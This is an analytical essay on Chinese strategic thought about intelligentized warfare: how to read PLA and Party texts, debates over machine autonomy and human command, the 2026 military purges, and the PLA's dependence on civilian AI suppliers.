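# Intelligentized warfare, technological self-reliance and regime security in Chinese strategic thought

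## Which Chinese texts show what Beijing thinks, and how far can they be trusted?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. PLA writers hold that artificial intelligence (AI) is bringing about a new form of war, intelligentized warfare, in which AI speeds up or performs sensing, deciding and striking. The Party teaches that China's security depends on technological self-reliance, the ability to make critical technology without foreign suppliers.

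Together, the two ideas raise the question of how Beijing would interpret another state's attempt to disable most of China's capacity to train or run advanced AI, by embargo, sabotage or force. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing would see it as a threat to the survival of Party rule, as economic competition, or as something in between. Its response would presumably differ a good deal depending on its interpretation.

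Two terms come up throughout the dispute. Regime security, which Chinese officials call "political security", means the safety of Party rule and the socialist system. Core interests are the few interests that Beijing officially says it will never trade away. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study of how Beijing signals that it may use force, lists Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang as core interests. Goto, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, also includes maritime rights.

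Almost none of the evidence comes from inside the leadership's meetings. It consists of published texts, and these differ enormously in weight.

### How Chinese military thought is layered

*People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a report by Burke, Gunness and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, sorts Chinese military thought into three layers. Party leaders supply a guiding theory, which draws on Marx, Mao and later leaders up to Xi. The Central Military Commission turns this into military strategy and issues "strategic guidelines", which define the kind of war the PLA must prepare for. The commission and the Academy of Military Sciences, one of the PLA's two leading institutes, then work out operational concepts and doctrine, which describe how forces would fight.

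The 1990s offer a clear example of an idea passing down through the layers. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, and his strategists watched American precision strikes in the 1991 Gulf War and judged that China was badly prepared to face such weapons in a conflict over Taiwan. In 1993 Jiang changed the guidelines to "local wars under modern, high-tech conditions". The new guideline came with a rule of thumb for combat, "three attacks, three defenses", which meant attacking stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and helicopters, and defending against precision strikes, electronic warfare and reconnaissance. New operations regulations followed in 1999. In 2015 Xi revised the guidelines and told the PLA to win "informatized local wars", which depend on networks, sensors and control of information.

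Outsiders can't read the middle layer directly. Joel Wuthnow, a PLA specialist at the US National Defense University, points out in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* that the commission has not published its guidelines in recent years. Foreign readers have only the Party's theory above that layer and the textbooks and essays below it, so much of PLA studies consists of guessing at the actual strategy from the books that officers read.

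Chinese writing about war is also political. Burke and colleagues describe military theory as guiding the PLA "in a manner that reinforces CCP political authority", and events in 2026 support this. In September the Party expelled Zhang Youxia, a former vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the former chief of its joint staff, for violations of discipline and law. Two days later the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, declared in a front-page editorial that the punishment had "eliminated a major hidden political danger" for the Party and the military (The New Indian Express, *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece*, 2026). Although the case arose from corruption, the newspaper treated it as a matter of political control. Officers who write about algorithms or drones for the same newspaper are also expected to reinforce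 the Party's authority.

### Who speaks with what authority

The issuing body's place in the institutional hierarchy determines how much authority a Chinese text carries, as Miller says in a quotation in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). The ranking below lists kinds of text from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What a reader can take from it |
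| --- | --- | --- |
| Xi's speeches; Central Committee documents | The top leadership | The line that everyone below must follow |
| Government white papers | The State Council, China's cabinet | Approved public wording, with foreigners much in mind |
| Ministry statements | The ministry concerned | Beijing's position on one dispute at one moment |
| Books from the National Defense University and the Academy of Military Sciences | The PLA's two leading institutes | What senior officers learn about war |
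| Essays in *PLA Daily* and military journals | The author, with the editors' consent | Ideas in circulation |
| Individual scholars and retired officers | The speaker | One view, sometimes a well-informed one |

Sources within the same row also differ in authority. Godwin and Miller show that authority rises from a comment at a Foreign Ministry press briefing to a formal statement by the ministry's spokesman, then to a statement by the ministry itself, and then to one in the name of the government. In *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, an editorial outranks a "commentator article", and both represent the leadership's views, unlike ordinary signed articles. The paper also prints pieces under pen names such as "Zhong Sheng", which are homophones for an institution or its role. Specialists call these pieces quasi-authoritative. An editorial in *PLA Daily* represents the view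 of that paper as an institution, so it ranks well above an officer's essay on an inside page, though Godwin and Miller place it a step or more below *People's Daily*.

A text's political rank is a poor guide to how much it reveals about military planning, as white papers show. Chang, a researcher at Taiwan's Society for Strategic Studies, examined the 2015 paper on military strategy and noted that its publisher, the State Council Information Office, is also the Party's office for external propaganda. A few senior colonels presented the paper to the press. According to Chang, PLA planners do not take direction from such documents and rarely quote them, and the documents mostly present the image of the PLA that Beijing wants foreigners to have. Mattis (2015), in *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, is more generous, arguing that useful propaganda has to contain some truth and that the white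 papers are good for basic terms, concepts and policies. Both views are compatible with treating a white paper as strong evidence of what Beijing has decided to assert in public but weak evidence of how the PLA would fight.

It is also worth reading the Chinese originals, because official English translations can omit important admissions. The State Council Information Office published *China’s National Security in the New Era* (2025) in May 2025, and Goto describes it as the first public document of its kind. In a passage on domestic risks, the Chinese text includes an admission that others still control some of China's "key core technologies", the Party's term for strategically decisive technologies, especially those that China cannot yet make alone. The official English version leaves out both this admission and the next clause, on the shaky footing of the economic recovery, so the translators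 may have been cutting signs of weakness in general rather than hiding anything about technology. Even so, someone who read only the English would miss the sentence most relevant to self-reliance.

Translation also blurs the political vocabulary. The Information Office's English version of the white paper describes national security as "grounded in political security", while China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, called political security "the fundamental task" in its summary of the same paper. An argument based on the word "task" therefore depends on a translator's choice of wording.

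### The Science of Military Strategy

Among military texts, Western analysts rely most on *The Science of Military Strategy*, but several books share that title. The Academy of Military Sciences published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. China's National Defense University, which trains commanders from the rank of senior colonel upward, published its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and again in August 2020. The 2020 edition, which matters most for AI, is a National Defense University textbook, but analysts often credit it to the Academy.

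Someone who makes this mistake and takes the 2013 and 2020 books for successive editions of one work will attribute every difference to the passage of time, when some may reflect the differing views of two institutions. Kania (2015), in *The Latest Indication of the PLA’s Network Warfare Strategy*, distinguished between the two institutions when comparing the Academy's 2013 treatment of cyber conflict with the university's 2015 one. The 2017 and 2020 revisions, which Wuthnow compared, are best suited to tracing change because they came from the same university, under the same lead editor, with almost the same chapters.

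Both institutions write collectively. Mattis credits the 2013 edition to 35 researchers at the Academy, who coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments. For the 2020 edition, one to three specialists drafted each chapter, and a team under Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, the university's deputy commandant, compiled them. This process leaves little room for one writer's private theory, so a new passage is likely to reflect something the editors wanted senior officers to learn.

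Analysts disagree about how much can be inferred from the 2020 edition. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025) calls it a "decisive doctrinal turn" towards war with AI at its centre. Wuthnow argues more cautiously in China Brief that the books are teaching materials and not doctrine as such, that they probably draw on classified documents, and that the 2020 revision does not fundamentally rethink Chinese strategy. Wuthnow's reading fits the evidence better. The 2020 edition still describes future wars as "informationized local wars" (another translation of "informatized"), with increasingly apparent intelligentized features, and a textbook cannot change doctrine on its own authority. The edition does show that by 2020 senior commanders were being taught an idea that PLA analysts had studied for years.

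### Essays that pass for doctrine, and slogans that pass for noise

Foreign writers have often treated *Unrestricted Warfare* as China's master plan, making it the best-known case of a book mistaken for doctrine. Mattis stresses that the two PLA colonels who wrote it were thinking as individuals about the future of war. In his view, an analyst who ranks it above *The Science of Military Strategy* can say little about how the Chinese military has decided to fight.

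The same mistake happens on a smaller scale with newspaper essays. *China military watch* (Lyons Jones and Davis, 2020) summarises a *PLA Daily* article by Tang Jiaming on catching an enemy unprepared. Tang breaks combat into a cycle of detection, judgement, decision and action, and argues that the side that completes it faster gains the advantage. Lyons Jones and Davis present this as insight into how the PLA seeks a tactical edge, and they may be right, since they see official media as feeding into doctrine. But Tang was recommending what the PLA should do. A published recommendation shows that the editors found an idea acceptable, and it may even mean that the PLA does not yet follow it. The problem is widespread. Erickson's *Observations on PLA Studies* quotes a complaint by Mattis that English-language reports cite retired and academic officers far more than senior commanders.

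Readers who have learned to distrust Chinese rhetoric can wrongly dismiss a formula because it sounds like boilerplate. On November 7, 1978, the Chinese Foreign Ministry protested about clashes on the border with Vietnam and declared that Beijing had "exercised the greatest restraint and forbearance". Three days later a *People's Daily* editorial told Hanoi not to "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings". On December 13 the ministry announced that there was a limit to China's forbearance. A second editorial, on December 25, ended "Don't complain later that we did not give you clear warning in advance." Chinese troops attacked on February 17, 1979. Godwin and Miller find similar sequences before China went to war in Korea in 1950 and with India in 1962. In each case the stock wording was meaningful because increasingly senior bodies used it and the phrases escalated in a known order.

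But the phrases don't reliably predict military action. Beijing moved up the same scale of warnings over Taiwan four times between 1991 and 2004 without attacking, even in 1999, when its warnings reached the highest levels of authority and sharpness. Godwin and Miller take this restraint partly as a sign that the warnings worked, which is plausible but hard to prove. Wong (2022), a preliminary draft that analyses more than 10,000 *People's Daily* articles, argues that Beijing plays up the importance of a dispute before it escalates, to win support and soften opposition. If so, strong rhetoric can be a sign of coming action and still misstate how much the leaders care. The cases are also an imperfect guide to AI, because Godwin and Miller drew their scale from crises over borders, neighbouring allies and Taiwan, none of which centred on an attempt to cripple a Chinese industry.

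### What no published text can settle

Authorised texts are most useful as evidence of a position that an institution keeps endorsing. In the 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office wrote of safeguarding China's sovereignty, security and "development interests". The last is the official term for China's claim to grow and advance technologically without others holding it back. The Central Committee used the same three terms in October 2026 when it set out the Party's tasks, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported. When a formula recurs at that level, officials have to work within it, whatever they think of it privately. But the formula does not show which interest would give way if the three conflicted.

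Outside analysts cannot know what Chinese leaders privately believe, and they can know little about how those leaders would act in a crisis. Godwin and Miller concede that no outsider knows for certain how Beijing makes decisions under pressure. Writing in 2013, they described an opaque Politburo Standing Committee at the top, which a growing number of ministries, military departments, think tanks and companies were trying to influence. They could not measure how much influence the PLA had.

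The military side of that picture has since changed. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Corruption in the People's Liberation Army* describes how the Central Military Commission shrank from seven members in 2023 to two in 2026, and concludes that the latest investigations cut Xi off further from military advice. The two are Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who also holds a post in the body that polices discipline in the armed forces. Most of the textbooks and all of the crises described above date from when the commission had more generals, which is a reason to trust them less as a guide to what Xi would hear, and decide, in the next crisis.

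## What do PLA writers mean by intelligentized warfare?

PLA writers divide modern war into stages, each with its own decisive technology. In mechanized war, engines, armour and firepower determine the outcome. In informatized war, the side with better sensors and networks wins because it can see more of the battlefield and coordinate its forces. In intelligentized war, the next stage, both sides have more information than any staff could read, and the advantage goes to the side that turns it into good decisions sooner, relying heavily on AI to do so.

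*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, found that most of the Chinese writers it surveyed described intelligentized warfare without defining it. It also found that they tend to use "intelligent warfare" for AI in combat and "military intelligentization" for any military use of AI, though they often use the two terms together.

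### From mechanized to intelligentized war

The belief that technology pushes war from one stage to the next has Marxist roots. PLA Daily's *Grasping the Timing and Momentum of Military Intelligentization* (2026), an essay from October, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies adopt a technical advance, it changes how they fight almost by force, and "often against the will of the commander". An officer who accepts this has little reason to doubt that intelligentized war is coming. The remaining questions are how soon it will come and who will be ready for it.

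Official documents took up the idea gradually. The 2015 white paper on military strategy described weapons that were becoming "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned", as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. In October 2017 Xi told the Party's 19th Congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". In July 2019 the State Council Information Office's defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), said that war was evolving faster towards its informatized form and that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon".

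Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies read that last phrase as a hint that Beijing had become aware of a new form of war. In the first half of the sentence, the Chinese government still described informatized war in 2019 as something the world was moving towards, so intelligentized war was one step beyond a stage that nobody had finished.

The Central Military Commission also rewrote its strategic guidelines in these years, though outsiders know of this only second-hand. The postscript to the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* gives new "military strategic guidelines for the new era" as one reason for revising the book. Wuthnow infers in China Brief that the commission set them some time after the October 2017 congress. The textbook also reports that the "basic operational form", the official judgement about the dominant kind of fighting, changed from "integrated joint operations"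 to "multi-domain integrated joint operations". The new term means close coordination on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in the "cognitive domain" of people's perceptions and judgement. In November 2020 the commission issued a new outline for joint operations.

The formula that the textbook passes on is about joint operations and doesn't mention AI, so it would oversimplify to say that the PLA changed its guidelines in 2020 to put AI at the centre. The 2020 version does add AI throughout the rest of the book. Its postscript describes a "major trend" in which war is shifting from informatization to intelligentization, and most of the chapters on the individual services now list intelligentization among the capabilities to develop. The passage on naval equipment, which in 2017 dealt with mechanized and informatized systems, now adds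 the need for research on "intelligentized equipment", and a new chapter on logistics calls for unmanned and intelligentized support.

### Why decisions come to matter more than information

The case for intelligentized warfare starts from what the previous stage, informatization, achieved. In *Grasping How Combat Systems Evolve towards Intelligentization* (*PLA Daily*, 12 November), Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) accept that informatization connected units and let armed forces collect huge amounts of data in real time, but say that people still process the data by traditional means and have become the bottleneck. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) add in *Understanding the Change in Ways of Knowing in Intelligentized War* (*PLA Daily*, 24 November) that judgement becomes less accurate once there is more information than a human brain can handle. If they are right, an extra radar can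 leave a commander worse off, and commanders who once had too little information now need software to discard some of it.

Competition is another reason to use AI. Sheng and colleagues argue that a force built around plans made in advance cannot cope with a drone swarm, because the swarm's behaviour is too uncertain, and that only AI can keep up with AI. They want AI inside the "OODA loop", an American term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The loop closely resembles the cycle in Tang Jiaming's earlier essay. By this reasoning, each military that automates gives its rivals a reason to do the same, whether or not any of them trusts the machines.

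Speed also changes what counts as a good decision. Zhang and Meng advise commanders to stop looking for the best plan, because on a fast battlefield it will have changed by the time the staff finds it. Software should quickly list the possible plans and estimate each one's cost and chance of success, so the commander can choose one that is good enough and adapts well. They also treat the enemy's intentions as a matter of probability. A commander who would once have guessed that an attack was coming from the north and massed forces there might instead receive an estimate of 60 per cent north and 40 per cent south, and divide the forces accordingly.

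Good staffs have always hedged, so what is new here is mostly the speed and the numbers, and the numbers are only as reliable as the data. Zhang and Meng welcome algorithms that find correlations too subtle for people to notice. This is a strength in a laboratory, but in a war the enemy is trying to fool the sensors, and people can't easily check a correlation they don't understand.

PLA writers name data, computing power and algorithms as the foundations of intelligentized warfare. Sheng and colleagues describe data from combat, training, exercises and trials as the raw material, which people have to label, clean and combine before a model can learn from it. They say computing power has to be available at the front as well as in data centres, so they stress "edge computing", which means processing data on or near the drone or ship that collects it. The algorithms they mention include reinforcement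 learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. They judge that such algorithms already approach or surpass people at recognising images, planning routes and generating plans. Part of this foundation comes from outside the armed forces through military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian technology serve the military and vice versa.

Combat data may be the hardest of these ingredients for the PLA to get. China has fought no large war since 1979, so its models have to be trained mainly on data from exercises, trials and other countries' wars. Zhang and Meng imagine a vast database of past wars, exercises and non-war operations, but they don't ask how well exercises resemble war.

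#### Swarms and teams

Faster decisions also require a different chain of command. Traditionally, reports pass up through layers of headquarters and orders come back down. Sheng and colleagues would replace much of this with rules that commanders write beforehand, covering when a unit may open fire, how far its authority extends and how it should coordinate with neighbouring units. Each unit then becomes a "micro decision centre" that senses, judges and acts within those rules. An unmanned swarm is the clearest example, since no central controller could steer hundreds of drones one by one, but Zhang and Meng apply the same idea to soldiers, reconnaissance platforms and command posts. They expect such a network to keep a basic cycle of perception and judgement going even after an enemy destroys a headquarters.

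PLA writers expect people and machines to divide the labour. Zhang and Meng say the human brain handles quality and the machine handles quantity, so software sorts signals while people weigh strategy and values. Sheng and colleagues also give machines the most dangerous assaults, and leave people to control risk and make ethical choices. The writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed also expected machines to extend war to places where people cannot easily operate, such as outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions.

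#### Attacks on the enemy's judgement

If better judgement wins wars, militaries have reason to attack the enemy's judgement. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found writers arguing that militaries would try to shape an opponent's perceptions by blocking, degrading or manipulating its data and algorithms, and by disabling the computers that run them. Zhang and Meng suggest that algorithms could search large volumes of intercepted communications to identify the habits of individual enemy commanders.

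Some Chinese authors write about controlling the enemy's will directly, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that several linked AI to Sun Tzu's ideal of winning without fighting. A paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Defense quotes the claim that, for Chinese thinkers, such control is the "core operational concept" of intelligentized warfare. "Core" seems too strong for the field as a whole, because the autumn 2026 essays in *PLA Daily* give far more space to filtering data and coordinating units than to controlling anyone's will.

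In 2020 the textbook's editors also added a section on wartime political work, the Party's effort to keep its troops loyal and its organisations intact during a war. According to Wuthnow, they warned that psychological warfare and attempts to incite defection had become "increasingly intense" in informatized and intelligentized wars. This warning connects military theory to regime security, because the danger is that an enemy could use new information technology to weaken the Party's control of its own army. But the passage is about hostile persuasion, so it is only weak evidence of how Beijing would interpret an attack on China's AI industry.

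### Finding and striking a ship

The table below shows how the theory would change a hypothetical PLA operation to find and hit an enemy destroyer moving among merchant ships. The right-hand column applies the methods that Sheng, Zhang and their co-authors recommend.

| Step | Informatized war | Intelligentized war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Satellites, aircraft and radars send reports up the chain, and staff officers piece them together | Algorithms compare radar, radio and image data within seconds and discard what is irrelevant |
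| Identify | Analysts match a contact against known ships and pass their judgement upwards | Software estimates the probability that the contact is the destroyer and revises it as the ship moves |
| Decide | Staff officers draft a few plans, and the commander picks the best | Software ranks many plans by cost and chance of success; the commander accepts one that is good enough, or has already set rules under which units may act alone |
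| Strike | Headquarters assigns launchers and timings from a plan | Drones and missile units divide the task among themselves within the rules and continue if they lose contact with headquarters |
| Learn | Officers write up the lessons afterwards | Models update during the battle, so the next attack takes account of how the ship defended itself |

Simple geometry explains why PLA writers care so much about time. If a ship travels at speed *v* and the attacker last saw it *t* hours ago, it can be anywhere within a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 30 knots, a 30-minute delay gives a radius of 15 nautical miles and an area of about 707 square nautical miles. Cutting the delay tenfold, to three minutes, shrinks the area a hundredfold, to about seven square nautical miles.

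The gain is smaller once the missile's flight time is included. If the missile takes ten minutes to arrive and receives no updates on the way, the total delays are 40 minutes and 13 minutes, and the area shrinks only about ninefold. That is still a large advantage, but faster thinking helps most when the sensors, communications and weapons are fast too.

The first two rows of the table differ mainly in degree, since informatized forces already use software to combine sensor data. The theory breaks with older practice at the decision, where a mistake would also do the most harm because the contact might turn out to be a tanker. As a safeguard, Sheng and colleagues propose that people review certain points in the chain and that the system hand the judgement over to them when its confidence is low. An enemy destroyer could exploit this by using decoys to keep the system's confidence low, which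 would force the PLA back to the slower human procedure and remove most of the gain in speed.

### From the debate of 2017–2020 to the essays of 2026

Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed how Chinese writers discussed these ideas when they were newer. They collected 52 articles from six outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the PLA, covering the period from the day of Xi's 2017 congress speech to 1 December 2020. Three-quarters came from PLA-affiliated publishers. They searched for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" and coded each article by theme. That method favours authors who already found the terms useful, so the survey offers little evidence about officers who thought the idea was a fad.

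The writers broadly agreed that AI would speed up every part of the OODA loop, but they disagreed about the consequences. Some argued that faster systems would favour whoever struck first and might make pre-emption attractive. Some thought cheap robots would make war more likely, either by reducing casualties and expense or by giving weaker countries a chance against stronger ones. The writers also noted that AI depends on electricity, networks and command centres, all of which an enemy can attack, and that corrupted data can cause it to make errors. They judged that AI at the time could solve only a narrow range of problems and responded badly to new situations. They raised several ethical concerns, including that soldiers who kill through a screen might grow numb to killing.

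Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA did not yet have an official understanding of what intelligentized warfare fundamentally was, and that it would probably need one before it could develop doctrine.

Six years later, PLA writers still name the same elements, but they worry less that AI systems will be narrow and inflexible and now expect them to learn while they fight. PLA Daily's *How to Learn War from War in the Intelligent Age* (2026), a 3 November essay whose title borrows a phrase from Mao, describes combat systems that analyse the enemy, absorb lessons and repair their own weaknesses during a war. Sheng and colleagues conclude that any advantage a force has on the first day will not last, and that the longer the war continues, the more it favours the side whose systems improve faster.

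That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the older enthusiasm for first strikes, which assumed that speed at the start would decide the war. It also makes the industrial base more important. A military that expects to retrain its models during a war needs chips, data and engineers throughout, so it would suffer more from an embargo or an attack on data centres than one that only installs finished software. Sheng and colleagues' theory therefore gives the PLA a military reason to fear an embargo, although they do not discuss embargoes.

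They also describe how a force would change over time, though they give no dates. At first, it adds AI to its existing structure and gets local improvements, while officers collect data and learn how far to trust the machines. Once AI becomes indispensable, the force has to adopt flatter organisations, mixed groupings from several domains and partial autonomy. In the last stage, the system senses, decides and adapts largely by itself, and the problem becomes keeping it under control.

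The 2026 writers are more specific about the dangers than those in the CNA survey. Sheng and colleagues warn that even developers can't fully see why an AI system recommends a particular plan, which makes errors hard to detect and blame hard to assign. They want testing before deployment and a traceable record of how the system reached its answer. They also fear that an enemy could poison the data of one node and that automatic decisions might spread the error until the whole system collapsed. This risk grows with the connectedness that makes the system fast. They propose spreading functions across many platforms and isolating faults quickly.

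Xi has endorsed the general direction. On 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, he called for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, further development of the PLA's network information system, and a gradual effort to build "an intelligent military system", as the phrase appears in Xinhua's official English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese report on the session (2026) uses *zhinenghua*, the word PLA theorists use for "intelligentized", so the connection to their theory is not visible in the English. The Chinese report also ties the task to the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030.

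A statement by Xi to the Politburo carries more authority than any essay or textbook on the subject. But Xi gave AI only part of one sentence, and the word "gradually" hardly suggests urgency. Much of the session concerned politics, and the Chinese report covers loyalty before technology. Xi demanded the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces and called for a continued fight against corruption, with tighter supervision of major projects.

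### May machines decide?

PLA writers largely agree on using AI to sort data, but they disagree about whether a machine may ever choose to attack. Most of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey wanted people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, while allowing machines more freedom in tactical fighting. Many seemed to be influenced by the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. They also argued that war is a contest between human wills, and that machines lack human creativity and flexibility. A minority expected machines to eventually replace people completely, because future combat would be too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

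Anyone who believes that the side with the faster decision loop wins, and that people slow the loop, has accepted most of the minority's case for taking people out of it. Limits on autonomy would then have to rest on other grounds, such as safety, responsibility or political control.

Sheng and colleagues try to combine machine autonomy with human control. They describe a progression in which a person first approves each step ("in the loop"), then supervises and can intervene ("on the loop"), and may finally stand outside the loop while the system adapts by itself. Yet they also call the human the "final arbiter" and demand that people keep ultimate control. They reconcile the two by moving the human decision earlier, so that people write the rules that machines later apply.

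Whether this counts as human control depends on what one thinks a decision is. In the destroyer example, a commander who has authorised strikes on any enemy warship inside a certain area has, in one sense, decided to sink the ship before it appears. That will satisfy someone who thinks responsibility attaches to the rule, but not someone who thinks it requires a judgement about this particular ship, which might be a tanker. The arrangement also has an attraction for a Party that prizes obedience, since whoever writes the rules controls every unit that follows them. But the Party would have to trust the software to follow them, even in situations that the people who wrote the rules never imagined.

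#### Lim's count of PLA Daily articles

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, measured how often articles in the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, favor leaving final decisions to human commanders. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and identified roughly 57,000 about AI, command or Party control. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision on AI-assisted operations to the commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number about AI rose from 967 to 2,513.

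The first figure grew 3.4-fold and the second 2.6-fold, so the message about commanders kept up with the newspaper's growing enthusiasm for AI. Articles that link AI to command are a better comparison, and they roughly tripled. Most of the increase in reassurance therefore seems to come from the newspaper discussing AI in command more often, and little, if any, from it stressing the message more each time.

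Lim searched the full text of each article for Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted if it placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a person, using wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". No one read and classified the articles individually. Such a search is good at measuring how often a formula appears but much weaker on meaning. It could miss an author who defends human control in unusual words, or count one who mentions the formula only to qualify it. Lim acknowledges this and also stresses that the newspaper, as the Central Military Commission's official organ, can't reveal what officers privately believe. The counts establish that the institution has repeatedly authorised this position on human control and has not revised it.

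The newspaper usually argues on professional grounds. As Lim summarises it, only a human commander can bear the risks of war and the responsibility for it. This argument is a little surprising in a publication whose job is to reinforce the Party's authority, and it makes the quality of the commanders important.

#### The purge and the machines

Lim sees a contradiction here, because the PLA was insisting that experienced commanders were irreplaceable just as it was running out of them. In September the Party announced the expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, who had been under investigation since January 2026. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Their removal left the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department empty for the first time since the Cultural Revolution, and Zhang Shengmin, the only general still on the commission,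 has never commanded troops in the field.

Lim also argues that the purges and the embrace of AI both happened because Xi does not fully trust the PLA's competence. On this reading, Xi removes commanders he distrusts, hopes that machines will make up for the PLA's weaknesses, and is willing to tolerate a hollowed-out Central Military Commission.

Zhang and Meng's essay, published three months after Lim's, offers some support. They write that AI can turn the art of command from the sudden insight of a few military geniuses into a shared resource that keeps improving, and that a commander could quickly consult large models instead of relying on experience handed down between generations. That would appeal to an army short of experienced generals.

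Other evidence counts against Lim's explanation. Xi was already pressing for faster intelligentization in 2017, five years before he appointed the commanders who have since been purged. PLA writers have long used the slogan "five incapables" to criticize commanders who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, yet Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed AI as a remedy. Sheng and colleagues also expect the demands on people to rise as systems become more intelligentized, which would make a shortage of good commanders worse. The contradiction Lim identifies is real, and the claim about Xi's motives is plausible, but it cannot be tested with newspaper counts. A leader might purge generals for disloyalty and pursue AI because the Americans have it, without connecting the two.

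### Doctrine, aspiration or both?

Xi's instruction and the textbook's new passages establish that moving toward intelligentized warfare is official policy, but fighting this way is still an aspiration. The new edition of the PLA's official dictionary of military terms suggests that its working vocabulary is still that of informatized war.

The PLA began issuing that dictionary to the whole force in 2026, replacing the 2011 edition. It matters because officers are meant to use its definitions in orders and training. Kang and Jia (2026), in *New Terms in the New Military Dictionary Reflect a Clear Focus on Preparing for War*, reported in *PLA Daily* on 29 November that the editors had updated more than 80 per cent of the content. "Unmanned swarm saturation attack", an assault with more drones than the defences can handle, appears for the first time, as does "bionic robot technology". At least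 some of the theory therefore now has standard terms. But an expert from the Academy of Military Sciences who worked on the dictionary told the reporters that it met the needs of joint operations "under future informatized conditions". Kang and Jia likewise present its many entries on information as the outline of an informatized military in transition. They mention no entry for intelligentized warfare itself, though a short news report would not list everything.

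This echoes the wording of the 2020 textbook and counts against Mayer's reading of that book as a decisive turn. The academy's expert did not say that AI-centred war had already become the PLA's dominant paradigm, despite having an obvious opportunity to do so.

*Striving to Be First on the Intelligentization Track* (Zhang Xicheng, 2026), a *PLA Daily* essay meant to rouse its readers, is also candid about the PLA's problems. Zhang calls preparation for intelligentized war a compulsory exam question that rewards whoever answers first, and warns that a military that falls slightly behind will find it hard ever to catch up. But according to Zhang, commanders in some units with new equipment still plan from old experience and use intelligentized platforms with the mindset of mechanized war. Zhang argues that even advanced devices are only "technological ornaments" where data does not flow and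 trained people are lacking, and that systems do not amount to combat power if they stay in laboratories and on display stands, untested against a determined opponent.

One essay can't show how common these failings are, and a writer who wants reform has reason to dwell on them. Still, *PLA Daily* probably wouldn't have printed the complaint if its editors thought the problem was imaginary. The complaint suggests that many units are at best in the early phase that Sheng and colleagues describe, in which AI improves parts of an otherwise unchanged force. If so, a foreign effort to cripple Chinese AI would hurt the PLA's present ability to fight less than its attempt to become the military that Xi has demanded. Officers who share Zhang Xicheng's fear of falling permanently behind might still find that alarming.

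## How far does the PLA depend on China's civilian AI industry?

Damage to China's AI companies would weaken the PLA only to the extent that the PLA gets its AI from them. Washington defends its chip export controls partly by assuming that the PLA depends on these companies, and Chinese officials would need the same assumption to call an attack on the AI industry an attack on national defence. The public evidence partly supports this assumption. The PLA buys from a great many civilian suppliers, but mostly in small amounts and seldom for major weapons.

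### Who supplies the PLA

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi later made central to defence policy, also brings civilian industry into military work. Officials now use the phrase less in public, but *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) finds that the policy's goals haven't changed. A 2017 law also obliges every organisation to assist with intelligence work. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the Party, but concedes that practical friction slows adoption.

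Contracts are a better guide than legal powers to what the PLA actually gets. McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two.

| Supplier | Known value of contracts | Average contract | Leading winner |
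| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned firms | $242.9m | $747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group (90 contracts) |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | $100.8m | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital (20) |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4m | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences (92) |

State-owned firms took about 63 per cent of the known contract value, but firms that report no state ownership won the most contracts (764) and made up 243 of the 338 organisations. Many of them probably have indirect ties to the state. Most are also very different from the companies that build China's leading language models. CSET counted drones, simulators, logistics systems and data collection as AI-related, and the typical private supplier is a small firm founded after 2010 that sells one or two such products.

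Sichuan Tengden, a private firm, sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. The firm's founder had earlier helped to design the J-10 fighter at a state aircraft institute, so the firm drew on expertise from the state defence industry.

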